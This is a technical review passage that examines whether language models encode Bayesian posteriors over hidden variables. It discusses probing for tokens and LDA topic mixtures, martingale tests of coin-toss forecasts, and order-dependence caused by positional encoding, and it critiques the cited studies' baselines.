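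These low scores are mainly due to next-token training, which does little to reward storing the input, rather than to limited capacity. When Badger trained a transformer of the same width to compress text into one vector for later reconstruction, as an autoencoder does, a newly trained decoder identified 33.5% of the tokens. For the masked mixer, an architecture without attention, the figure was 77% after autoencoder training and 5.5% after next-token training.

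Much larger pretrained models did only slightly better on texts of this length, and much better on short ones:

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 1b | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3 0.6b | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

These percentages need a benchmark for the same reason the tenth-token test did. A decoder could guess some words from the subject of a text alone, and common words without any information about the text. Both untrained architectures scored exactly 4.67%, which suggests that this is roughly the level of blind guessing. Recovery is also higher when the text is more predictable. For BERT, an older model, recovery at 16 tokens was 40% on general web text and 72% on mathematical text. Badger attributes this difference to the lower diversity of the mathematical texts.

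These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem, because an embedding can identify a text uniquely even if a decoder trained for days recovers only about 5% of its tokens. The results support Zhang and colleagues to the extent that training on prediction doesn't turn embeddings into readable transcripts. They are less reassuring about the tenth-token test, which involves only ten tokens, because the decoder identified about a third of the tokens in the nearest comparison, the 16-token column. They also don't show that training made the networks discard anything, since the untrained transformer retained only slightly less than the trained one.

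### Useless information and capacity pressure

An online post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, tests the expectation that a network drops information once it no longer helps prediction. The post extends the experiments in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by adding a "coin" to the hidden Markov process. The coin is a random outcome that affects the process for a while and then becomes irrelevant. The data are not exchangeable, but the design has an advantage over the tenth-token test, because it makes clear when a past outcome has stopped mattering.

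The transformer kept the coin's outcome in its internal vectors long after it had stopped being useful for prediction. To check that the outcome was no longer useful, the experimenter removed the direction separating the average vectors for the two outcomes, and predictive accuracy did not change. Removing the same information while the outcome still mattered raised the loss sharply, so the removal method worked.

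Narrowing the vectors did not by itself remove the outcome. According to the post, attention can access the original token and recompute the result, so a narrow vector does not really limit what the network can retain. The network lost information about the coins, starting with the oldest, only when the experimenter combined narrow vectors with many successive coins.

This result suggests that accurate prediction doesn't imply a compact embedding. A network with spare capacity may keep information it doesn't need, and the transformer in the preprint has 128 numbers to represent a posterior that depends on three. Older coins were lost first, which also suggests a check on exchangeable data. A token's age doesn't affect its value for prediction in such data, so if the second token were consistently harder to recover than the eighth, the cause would be the network rather than the statistics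 of the task.

### A more demanding test

The tenth-token test would be better if the probe predicted the difference between $x_i$ and the average of all the tokens before the last, instead of $x_i$ itself. An observer with only an order-free summary and the last token can do no better than guess zero, so the benchmark would fall from 0.56 to 0 at every sequence length. Any reliable success on held-out sequences would then show that the embedding retains information about particular positions.

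Sequence length and embedding width need to vary together. For the preprint's normal data, a summary of $n$ tokens plus the last one gives an $R^2$ of $n/(2(n-1))$ for each earlier token. A linear probe on an embedding of $k$ numbers, with $k$ smaller than $n$, can reach at most $(n+k)/(2n)$ on average over all the tokens, however cleverly the network stores them, because its predictions can vary in only $k$ dimensions. The table shows what this means for two widths:

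| Tokens | Summary alone | Linear limit, width 128 | Linear limit, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Ten tokens at width 128 was a sensible choice. A summary of a very short sequence already reveals most of its tokens, while a linear probe on 500 tokens would give noisy estimates almost regardless of what the network had stored. Testing lengths up to about 100 would show whether recovery declines as the sequence grows. Testing narrower networks would show whether any stored tokens are lost while the mean and standard deviation remain recoverable.

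Researchers should also run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network. Random layers roughly average their inputs and preserve the latest token, so the probes might recover the mean, recover the tenth token perfectly and estimate the other tokens noisily, as Zhang and colleagues found. If the earlier tokens were harder to recover after training than before, that would be good evidence that the network had learned to summarise.

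The probes should range from an exact linear fit to networks with one or more hidden layers. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings before fitting would separate prominent information from faint information like that in the example with $u$ and $v$. For coin tosses, the test set should contain only patterns that the probe has not seen. Otherwise, a large probe could learn which embedding belongs to which pattern, because 3,000 training sequences would include many of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten tosses.

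Even then, a transformer would not have to store information selectively, because attention gives it access to earlier tokens. The online post proposes repeating the coin experiment with a state-space model, which carries a state forward from token to token and cannot look back. Trained on exchangeable sequences, such a model would have to fit everything it needs for later predictions into that state. Researchers could then probe the state to compare how well the totals and the individual tokens can be recovered as the state gets smaller.

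## Topic mixtures in pretrained language models

In the earlier experiments, researchers chose the distributions that generated the sequences. Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, and its words are not exchangeable. Zhang and colleagues therefore narrowed the question to one component of text, the mixture of topics in a document. They took their definition of a topic from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model introduced by David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan in 2003. Their probes recovered LDA's topic mixtures from the embeddings of several pretrained models, but a probe can also recover part of this information from an untrained network.

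### How LDA generates a document

A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four words, two topics might look like this:

| Topic | goal | team | oven | salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cooking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

All documents share the same topics but mix them in different proportions. Following the account in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025), LDA generates a document in three steps:

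1. Draw the document's topic mixture $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several proportions that sum to one.
2. For each word position, draw a topic at random according to $\theta$.
3. Draw the word from that topic's distribution.

If a document is 70% sport and 30% cooking, the probability that any given word is "oven" is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 0.155. Writing $\beta_k(w)$ for the probability of word $w$ under topic $k$, the probability of a whole document is

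$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\int p(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{k}\theta_k\,\beta_k(w_n)\Big)\,d\theta.$$

Given a document's topic mixture, LDA multiplies the probabilities of its words, so their order doesn't matter and the words are exchangeable. In the terms of de Finetti's theorem, each document has a hidden word distribution, which LDA restricts to mixtures of a fixed set of topics. With five topics and 1,000 word types, a mixture has four free parameters, while an arbitrary distribution over the vocabulary has 999.

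The forecast for the next word depends on the past only through the expected mixture:

$$p(w_{n+1}\mid w_{1:n})=\sum_k \mathrm{E}[\theta_k\mid w_{1:n}]\;\beta_k(w_{n+1}).$$

Five distributions over 1,000 words are almost never linearly dependent, so only one expected mixture can produce a given forecast. A perfect next-word predictor must therefore have embeddings that determine the expected mixture, as in the hidden Markov model. The embeddings need not determine how certain that estimate is. Suppose two topics, sport and cooking, have no words in common, and every mixture is equally likely before any words are seen. One sport word gives an expected mixture of 2/3 sport and 1/3 cooking, and so do 19 sport words and 9 cooking words, although the longer sequence makes the estimate more certain.

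If no two topics share a word, the prediction head already contains a probe for the topic mixture, as it did for the coin's bias. The probability of "goal" is the expected share of the sport topic times a constant, so the probabilities of one word from each topic are enough to recover the expected mixture. When topics overlap, a linear layer with a softmax may only approximate the mixture.

The posterior is much harder to compute than in the conjugate models, because each word could have come from any topic. There are about $8\times10^{69}$ ways to assign five topics to 100 words. Grouping assignments with the same topic totals reduces this to 4.6 million terms, which a computer can handle, but with 20 topics, about $5\times10^{21}$ terms remain. For real corpora, researchers therefore use approximations. The two standard ones, according to *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), are Gibbs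 sampling, which repeatedly redraws the topic assignments at random, and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

### Topics in text whose order matters

*Deep de Finetti*, by Zhang and colleagues, extends its argument to natural language by treating exchangeability as a reasonable starting assumption for topics, though not for syntax. For example, shuffling the words of a recipe destroys its sentences, but a reader could still tell that the text is about cooking. This is a loose form of partial exchangeability, in which reordering changes the probability of the text but preserves the evidence about one hidden variable, the topic.

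A model of real text would need at least two hidden components: a topic mixture $\theta$ that lasts for the whole document and a local state that changes with every word. After "preheat the", grammar makes a noun likely, and the topic makes "oven" more likely than "team". A good predictor needs both components, so its embedding should contain information about the topics, among other things, but this doesn't imply that topics account for a large part of the embedding.

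The order of words can also carry topical information. "Bank" suggests finance after "savings" and geography after "river", but LDA treats a document as a bag of words, so it can only use the fact that "river" occurs somewhere in the document. A language model could therefore estimate the subject of a text better than LDA does, yet lose accuracy when the probe's output is scored against LDA's estimate.

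Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate case, in which only a fraction of the words in each synthetic document came from LDA. The transformer represented the topics when this fraction was large enough. Such a threshold is to be expected. If a topic's true share is 50%, the typical error in estimating it is 11 percentage points when 20 of 100 words are topical and 5 points when all of them are. Inferring topics also reduces the training loss less, because topics help to predict fewer words.

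### Five topics and a thousand word types

The main synthetic study in *Deep de Finetti* used 10,000 documents of 100 words each, with five topics and 1,000 word types. Zhang and colleagues tested values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$, which controls how evenly a document mixes its topics. At $\alpha=1$ every mixture is equally likely, and the largest topic makes up 46% of a document on average. At $\alpha=0.5$ the average rises to 55%, which makes the largest topic easier to identify.

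The study compared four ways to recover the topic mixture that generated each document: an autoregressive transformer, BERT, LDA and a trained word embedder. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. The word embedder gives each word a vector that does not depend on its context. Accuracy is the share of documents whose largest recovered topic matches their largest true topic.

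At $\alpha=1$, the autoregressive transformer, whose inference the experiment was meant to reveal, reached an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The word embedder, which cannot combine words in context, reached 79.4% and was also more accurate than the transformer at the other two settings.

Even an ideal observer couldn't infer a topic mixture exactly from 100 words, so these scores are best compared with what such an observer could achieve. If each word belonged to only one topic and the observer knew which, the most frequent topic in the document would be the true largest topic in about 88% of cases at $\alpha=1$. Overlap between topics lowers this ceiling, so the word embedder was probably closer to the ideal than its 79.4% score suggests.

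The word embedder succeeds because only word counts matter in LDA, and each word gives the same evidence wherever it occurs. A sum of suitable word vectors therefore keeps the information needed to infer the topic mixture, and attention contributes only the addition. The transformer may still have inferred topics, but high probe accuracy on these data doesn't require any inference inside a language model, because the probe can learn from its labelled examples which words indicate which topic.

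The accuracy measure also ignores most of the mixture, since it depends only on which topic is largest. If the true shares of the top two topics are 35% and 33%, an estimate that swaps them counts as wrong, even though it is very close to the true mixture. An estimate of 40% for a topic that makes up 90% of a document counts as correct as long as no other topic's estimate is higher.

### Models trained on other topics

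Zhang and colleagues tested whether the transformer contributed anything beyond the identity of the words. They generated five datasets, each with its own topics, and trained a model on each. They then probed every model on every dataset, which gave five matched pairs and twenty mismatched ones. In a mismatched pair, the model still receives every word and the probe still trains on the correct mixtures, so if the probe relied only on word identity, it would do as well on mismatched pairs as on matched ones.

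Linear probes recovered topics better on the datasets the models were trained on, so training on a particular set of topics affects how well a probe can recover them. This is a good answer to the objection that the results are due to the probe alone.

But the comparison may exaggerate how much training helps. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, by Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), examined one-layer transformers on documents that each come from a single topic. As with the Markov chains, the best predictor for known topics identifies the source, and the best one for an unseen topic, drawn uniformly from all word distributions, relies on the counts so far:

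$$p(w\mid\text{first } n\text{ words})=\frac{\text{count of }w+1}{n+V},$$

where $V$ is the number of word types. With 64 word types and 32 training topics, the transformer closely matched the first predictor on familiar topics. On new topics it did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

The models in *Deep de Finetti* had only five topics to learn, so they were probably at least as specialised. A mismatched model may have learned to treat two words alike because they share a topic in its training data, even if they belong to different topics in the test data. Its embeddings could then be worse for the probe than those of an untrained network. Adding an untrained network to the five models would separate the benefit of matched training from the harm of mismatched training.

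Cagnetta and Christensen also provide a way to estimate whether there was enough data to learn the topics. They show that a learner that makes the best possible use of $N$ documents of $L$ words, drawn from $K$ topics, has an average excess loss per word of about

$$\frac{K(V-1)}{2NL}.$$

The numerator contains the number of free parameters in the topics, and $NL$ is the number of words in the training data. For the sizes in *Deep de Finetti*, the formula gives 5 × 999 / (2 × 1,000,000), or about 0.0025. Mixed documents are harder to learn from than the single-topic documents the formula assumes, but there were still about 200 words for every parameter, so too little data probably doesn't explain the transformer's lower accuracy. Incomplete training or a format that the probe could not read well is a more plausible reason.

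The count-based strategy would have helped little in this study. After 100 words, a word that has occurred once gets a probability of 2/1,100 and one that has not gets 1/1,100, so the prediction is still almost uniform. To predict these documents well, a network has to learn the topics from the whole training set and then infer only the mixture from the current document.

The control does not show where in the network the learned information is. A transformer trained on the right topics might use attention to infer a mixture, or it might only have learned similar input vectors for words that occur together. The average of those vectors would contain most of the information required to predict the mixture.

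### Newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles

Natural documents have no true topic mixture to use as a target, so Zhang and colleagues fitted LDA to two collections and used the mixtures it inferred. One collection was 20 Newsgroups, which consists of posts from 20 online discussion groups. The other was WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They then trained probes to predict LDA's mixtures from the embeddings of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT. The accuracies below are for LDA models with 20 topics:

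| Collection | Best pretrained model | Untrained GPT-2 | Share of the untrained network's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 62.9% | 27.3% | 49% |
| WikiText-103 | 88.5% | 58.1% | 73% |

The improvement of 36 and 30 percentage points over the untrained network is the study's best evidence that pretraining makes topics easier to recover. But the untrained scores are also well above the 5% expected from random guessing among 20 topics. Some of this may come from a few common topics, which a probe could favour without any information about the document.

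The rest must come from the words. An untrained GPT-2 assigns each token a random vector, and its random layers preserve much of the average of these vectors. This average is a compressed record of the word counts. The record is imperfect because the vectors have far fewer dimensions (768 in the smallest GPT-2) than there are token types, but frequent words still have a clear effect on the average. With enough labelled documents, a linear probe can learn to associate the effect of "orbit" with one topic and that of "goalkeeper" with another.

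Once the topics are fitted, LDA's own estimate for a document also depends only on its word counts. A method with the full counts and enough computation could therefore reproduce the target exactly without a language model. The 88.5% measures how well a linear probe can imitate LDA from an embedding. To judge how impressive that is, one would want the score of the same kind of probe applied directly to the word counts.

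The average of the pretrained model's input vectors would be another useful baseline. Unlike the random vectors of an untrained network, these vectors encode what the model has learned about each word, but they contain no inference about the document. If their average scored nearly as well as the last layer, the result would be evidence of learned word meanings, not of a posterior over topics. This baseline is especially important because the researchers could choose the average embedding over all tokens when it scored better than a single token's embedding.

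The LDA mixtures that the probe is trained to predict are imperfect estimates that depend on the number of topics, the prior, which words are excluded and the random starting point of the fitting procedure. Two runs on the same collection can divide a subject differently, and a probe trained on one run would then disagree with the other for reasons unrelated to the language model. Matching the topics from two runs and measuring their agreement would show how high a score is possible. Newsgroup posts are often short and informal, which may make LDA's estimates noisier and partly explain the lower accuracy on that collection.

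Splitting each document in two would reduce the importance of the exact word counts. The language model would read the first half, and the probe would predict the mixture that LDA infers from the second. The two halves share a subject but not the chance variation in word choice, so recording that variation in the embedding would not improve the probe's predictions. A probe on the first half's word counts would still be needed for comparison, because those counts are also evidence about the subject.

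### Topics and perplexity

If topic inference helps prediction, models that predict better should tend to encode topics better. Researchers usually measure prediction quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 64 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 64 words.

In Cagnetta and Christensen's setting, when there are many topics, the first word of a document is almost uniform over the vocabulary, so the loss is close to $\log V$. Knowing the topic would lower the average loss to about $\log V-0.42$, which reduces perplexity by about a third (from 64 to 42 when $V=64$). A network that has learned the topics can approach this lower loss after relatively few words, once it has inferred which topic generated the document. The count-based predictor has no information about the topics and approaches it more slowly. Its excess loss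 after $n$ words is about $(V-1)/(2n)$ when $n$ is much larger than $V$, so it comes close only in documents with many more words than the vocabulary.

In natural text, perplexity is less closely tied to topic inference. A model's perplexity can fall because it gets better at grammar, recalling facts or copying names from earlier in the document, even if its estimate of the topic mixture doesn't improve. Models also have different vocabularies, which makes their per-token perplexities hard to compare. A correlation between perplexity and topic inference across several checkpoints of one model would be better evidence than a comparison of GPT-2 with Llama 2, but other abilities might improve at the same time and account for the lower perplexity.

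### How a transformer can learn topics

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) explains how a transformer could learn topics during training. It analyses a one-layer transformer that fills in missing words. The analysis assumes a simplified version of LDA in which each word belongs to exactly one topic, all words in a topic are equally likely, and documents are infinitely long.

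They first fixed the attention so that every position receives equal weight and trained only the input vectors, which the model also uses to score its output. They proved that the vectors that minimize squared loss have, on average, larger inner products between words from the same topic than between words from different topics. Such vectors are enough for nearly optimal predictions.

They then did the reverse by giving each word its own coordinate, so that the input vectors contained no information about topics, and training the value matrix, which transforms the vectors before attention averages them. The best matrix has a block for each topic. Apart from corrections for the masking, each visible word adds to the scores of all words in its own topic and no others. The model therefore estimates the topic mixture by a plain average. If 60% of the visible words belong to a topic of ten words,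 it gives each of those ten words a probability of about 6%.

With the value matrix fixed, the optimal attention gives more weight to words from the same topic, provided that documents contain many topics but only a small fraction of all those available. Training all the matrices together produces a similar two-stage pattern. In one experiment, the value matrix grew during the first 400 steps, while the key and query matrices, which determine the attention weights, stayed close to zero and grew only later. Li and colleagues explain that the key matrix's gradient contains the query matrix as a factor, and vice versa, so both gradients are tiny at first. The value matrix receives a larger gradient because the attention weights already sum to one.

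A language model can encode topics in its input vectors or in its attention layer, and either can compensate for the other. A probe on the last layer cannot distinguish these cases. Comparing layers can help, but the comparison needs to start with the input vectors, because they may carry topical information before the model has combined any words.

Li and colleagues also examined models pretrained on real text. They fitted LDA with 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia, kept the most characteristic words of each topic, and allowed each word to belong to only one. The table gives the average for pairs of words from the same topic divided by the average for pairs from different topics, using the shortest word lists (for BERT, about 15 words per topic):

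| Model | Similarity of input vectors | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| Untrained BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The untrained network shows no topical structure in this comparison, although untrained GPT-2 did fairly well with a probe. A probe is trained on topic labels, so it can learn which random vectors go with which topic. This comparison involves no such training, and random vectors for related words are no more alike than those for unrelated words. The ratios above 1 are therefore clear evidence that pretraining groups words by topic, at least for the unambiguous words in these lists.

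The similarity ratios are less useful for ranking the models, because the same difference of 0.08 gives a ratio of 1.2 for similarities of 0.46 and 0.38 but a ratio of 5 for 0.10 and 0.02. BERT's low ratio could simply mean that all its input vectors share a large component. The measurements also concern words in general, not the mixture in a particular document, so they explain how a model could infer a mixture but do not show that it does.

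### Models that fill in missing words

The theory behind the probing experiments is about predicting the next item, whereas BERT sees the words on both sides of a gap. For exchangeable data this makes little difference. Writing $x_{-i}$ for all the items except item $i$, the correct forecast for a single missing item is

$$p(x_i\mid x_{-i})=\int p(x_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_{-i})\,d\theta.$$

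An autoregressive model would need this same posterior predictive distribution after seeing those items in any order. Both kinds of training therefore reward inference about $\theta$. Li and colleagues mention a related 2022 result by Luo and others that a model with low masked-prediction loss can recover the posterior over topics.

The masked model also has more evidence per prediction, on average. When training hides 15% of a 100-word document, each prediction can draw on about 85 words. An autoregressive model's predictions draw on 50 words on average, and the first ones on almost none. If researchers average the embeddings over all positions, the autoregressive model's average therefore includes many embeddings computed from only a few words.

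BERT also has a reason, though a less obvious one, to represent topics at positions where the word is visible, which are the ones a probe normally reads. Training scores some of these visible words too. In the scheme that Li and colleagues use, which follows BERT's, 10% of the words selected for prediction stay unchanged and another 10% are replaced with random words from the vocabulary. The model must therefore judge whether a visible word is the original, and topics help it do so. If there are 1,000 word types and the context gives a word a probability of 0.01, the odds that it is the original and not a random replacement are about 10 to 1, but they fall to 1 to 10 if the probability is 0.0001.

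For these reasons, good topic recovery from BERT is not evidence against the theory, or evidence that next-word prediction is special. The synthetic study compares the two objectives more fairly because both of its models learned from the same kind of documents, whereas the pretrained models also differ in size, training data and vocabulary.

### Later work on topics and language models

*Deep de Finetti* tested BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 2 (2023), so its accuracies describe models several generations behind current ones. The theory gives no reason to expect stronger predictors to stop encoding topics, but a larger model might store them in a different layer or distinguish subjects that LDA merges.

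Later researchers have often combined topic models with language models instead of testing one against the other. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a topic model to take a language model's internal vector as input and match the language model's distribution over words. Because the topic model must express its output through a small number of topics, it produces an explicit topic mixture for each document. The paper interprets the language model's output as an implicit Bayesian prediction over hidden concepts. This interpretation motivates the method, but a good fit would not confirm it, since a mixture of topics can approximate many distributions over words whether or not Bayesian inference produced them.

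*Model Directions, Not Words* defines a topic as a distribution over directions in a language model's internal vector space, rather than over words. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and then runs LDA on counts of these directions. This could separate the two senses of "bank", which ordinary LDA treats as one word. Using these topics as a probe's target would be partly circular, however, because they come from the same kind of internal vectors that the probe reads. Taking the topics from one language model and the embeddings from another would reduce this problem.

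*Large Language Models Are Implicitly Topic Models* broadens the hidden variable to any concept that a text might share, and uses the idea to choose better examples for a prompt. It starts from the assumption that a language model's continuation depends on the earlier tokens only through this concept:

$$p(w_{t+1:T}\mid w_{1:t})=\int p(w_{t+1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid w_{1:t})\,d\theta.$$

The formula covers the whole continuation, so it corresponds to the stronger kind of predictive sufficiency, which the next-word forecast alone does not guarantee. If $\theta$ is only a topic mixture, the assumption is false for ordinary sentences, since the word after "preheat the" depends on those two words as well as the subject of the recipe. The assumption is more plausible when $\theta$ also includes the task and the format of the examples, but $\theta$ is then much harder to define independently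 and to use as a probe target.

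## Whether language models treat exchangeable data as exchangeable

De Finetti's theorem supplies a target for a probe only if the model's forecasts follow from some prior by Bayes' rule. Training on exchangeable data pushes a network towards such forecasts but does not guarantee them, and pretrained language models have mostly learned from text whose order matters. If a model's forecasts differ from those of a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable, the model may have no posterior over $\theta$ for a probe to find. Exchangeability constrains the forecasts, so researchers can check for this problem using only the model's outputs.

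### Reordering and the martingale property

The simplest check is to reorder the context. An exchangeable predictor must give the same forecast for all 120 arrangements of three heads and seven tails.

Another check compares the present forecast with the average of later ones. For the Beta(2, 8) coin, the forecast before any tosses is 0.2. A head would raise it to 3/11 and a tail would lower it to 2/11. Since a head has probability 0.2, the expected forecast after one more toss is

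$$0.2\times\tfrac{3}{11}+0.8\times\tfrac{2}{11}=0.2.$$

Forecasts that stay the same on average in this way form a martingale. The general condition is that, for every $k\ge1$,

$$p(x_{n+1}=x\mid x_{1:n})=p(x_{n+k}=x\mid x_{1:n}),$$

where the right-hand side averages over the unseen items in between. Exchangeability implies this condition because swapping items $n+1$ and $n+k$ leaves the joint probability unchanged. A model that violates it changes its forecast, on average, after reading tosses that it generated itself and that carry no new evidence about the coin.

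*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a transformer can ignore the order of its context and still fail the martingale condition. The earlier example from Fortini and colleagues also ignores order, but it fails the condition because, after a first 0, the probability of a 1 is $1-\alpha$ for the second item and $(1-\alpha)/2$ for the third.

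The reverse can also happen. Suppose a predictor keeps running totals $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails, multiplies both by a discount factor $\gamma$ before adding each new toss, and forecasts heads with probability $p=a/(a+b)$. Its expected next forecast is

$$\frac{\gamma a+p}{\gamma(a+b)+1}=p,$$

so it satisfies the martingale condition for every $\gamma$. But when $\gamma$ is below 1, recent tosses count for more than old ones, and reordering the context changes the forecast.

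### Coin tosses in pretrained models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had the model generate many continuations of 25 or 100 tosses. They then checked whether the average toss drifted along the continuations, and whether a toss was as strongly related to distant later tosses as to the next one. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian model with a uniform prior and used its results to set 95% intervals.

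Most models stayed within the intervals on the 25-toss continuations, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common at 100 tosses. The models did worse on normally distributed numbers, where all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on continuations half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is not Bayesian in these models. Their weakest evidence comes from long continuations, as they partly acknowledge. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of ceasing to treat the text as coin tosses, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A model could therefore fail often on long continuations even if its forecasts were nearly Bayesian at most steps.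 The failures on short continuations of normal data are harder to explain this way.

They also measured how quickly the spread among continuations shrank as the number of observed tosses grew. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian predictor. A predictor that discounts old tosses would also show this slower shrinkage, because it never accumulates much evidence.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct signs of discounting. All the models tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses, and those without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Including tosses in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three tosses noticeably improved the forecasts, but even 100 did not make them fully match the true bias.

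The researchers then showed the models 100 tosses, the first 50 from a coin with a bias of 0.75 and the rest from one with a bias of 0.25, and fitted the discounting rule to the forecasts. Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\gamma=1$. The best fits ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In a long sequence the latest toss has a weight of $1-\gamma$, so these values give it weights of 69% and 9%, compared with 1% in a plain average of 100 tosses.

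For Llama-3.1-8B, $\gamma$ was 0.88. Starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, the fitted rule gives heads a probability of 0.36 after five heads followed by five tails, and 0.64 after the same tosses in reverse order. An exchangeable predictor with that starting point would give 0.50 in both cases.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations from Bayes' rule to poor priors and describe the updating as broadly Bayesian. If the tosses are exchangeable, however, discounting older ones is an error in the updating itself. Their experiment can't show that models make this error on exchangeable data, because the coin's bias changed halfway through, and a Bayesian who allowed for such changes would also have discounted older tosses. Fitting the discount factor $\gamma$ to sequences with a constant bias would show whether they do.

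It is unclear how much larger models help. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable pretrained models revise their probabilities for propositions more coherently, but in the coin experiments, increasing Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters brought no clear benefit. *Martingale Score* (2025) extends the martingale test to beliefs that a model expresses while reasoning, by checking whether the initial belief predicts the direction of the later change. These tests of propositions measure coherence in general, but they don't test whether a model treats a sequence as exchangeable.

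### How order enters the forecast

A transformer can be sensitive to order even when every training sequence was exchangeable. Transformers often add a position vector to each token's vector, so when attention averages over a sequence of coin flips, the average depends on the positions of the heads as well as their number. The best possible weights would cancel this effect, but training puts little pressure on the weights to cancel it exactly.

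Suppose the correct forecast is 0.25 and a network gives 0.20 for half the orderings and 0.30 for the other half. Its average forecast is correct, but the variation adds just under 0.01 bits per toss to the expected loss. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, prove more generally that the expected excess loss for a random ordering equals the excess loss of the order-averaged forecast plus a nonnegative term for the variation between orderings.

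In one experiment, small transformers were trained on coin tosses with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. Without positional encoding, the variance of the forecast across orderings was about $4\times10^{-16}$, which is zero up to rounding. With it, the variance was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$, so forecasts typically moved by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. These shifts violate exchangeability but are far too small to matter for most probes.

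Chlon and colleagues infer that the violation comes from the positional encoding, not the transformer architecture. That holds for their networks, whose pooled readout ignores order when there is no positional encoding. A standard autoregressive transformer has another source of order-dependence, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Suppose a network has no positional encoding and attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones. Its first layer computes the fraction of heads so far at every position, and its second layer averages these fractions over the sequence. For heads, heads, tails, tails the fractions are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which average 0.79. For tails, tails, heads, heads they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21. The second layer's output therefore depends on the order of the flips. Later computation could discard the difference,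 but the architecture does not guarantee this.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* compares several remedies on linear regression data. Removing the positional embeddings from a GPT-2-style network improved its forecasts on sequences longer than those in training. An "exchangeable transformer" did much better still, with 0.2 million parameters instead of 9 million. It has no positional embeddings and represents each input and its output as a single token. But its context tokens still attend only to earlier ones, so with several layers it could retain some order-dependence.

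Order has a much larger effect in pretrained models. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same 16 examples of a prediction task in 16 different orders. The variance across orderings was 0.0051, which for a probability is a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. When they restarted the position numbers within each example, without changing the weights or the words, the variance fell by a factor of 21, to 0.00024, so most of the order-dependence came through the position numbers. Restarting the numbers also raised the loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636, perhaps because the model was not trained on such numbering.

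Even so, the average forecasts can be good. After 256 tosses, the forecasts of Qwen2.5-7B and its 14-billion-parameter counterpart were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than those of a Bayesian with a Beta(½, ½) prior. (The researchers first mixed in 1% of a uniform forecast to avoid probabilities near zero.) At that length almost any sensible rule agrees with the Bayesian, so short contexts are more informative. After four tosses, the 7B model's order-averaged forecasts were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to the raw fraction of heads, but only 0.017 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to Laplace's rule $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is itself Bayesian with a uniform prior. The model evidently smooths small samples much as a Bayesian would, but these data barely distinguish one prior from another.

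### Recovering a prior and posterior from continuations

Passing these tests would show that forecasts are consistent with some prior, but would not identify that prior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover the prior and posterior by letting the network continue the sequence. A Bayes-filtered transformer is trained on sequences that are each generated from a hidden draw of $\theta$, like most of the small transformers in the probing experiments.

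The method uses the earlier result that, for an exchangeable predictor, the fractions of heads in many long sampled continuations follow the posterior. If the network starts with no tosses, the fractions follow its prior instead. The method needs no access to the network's internal vectors.

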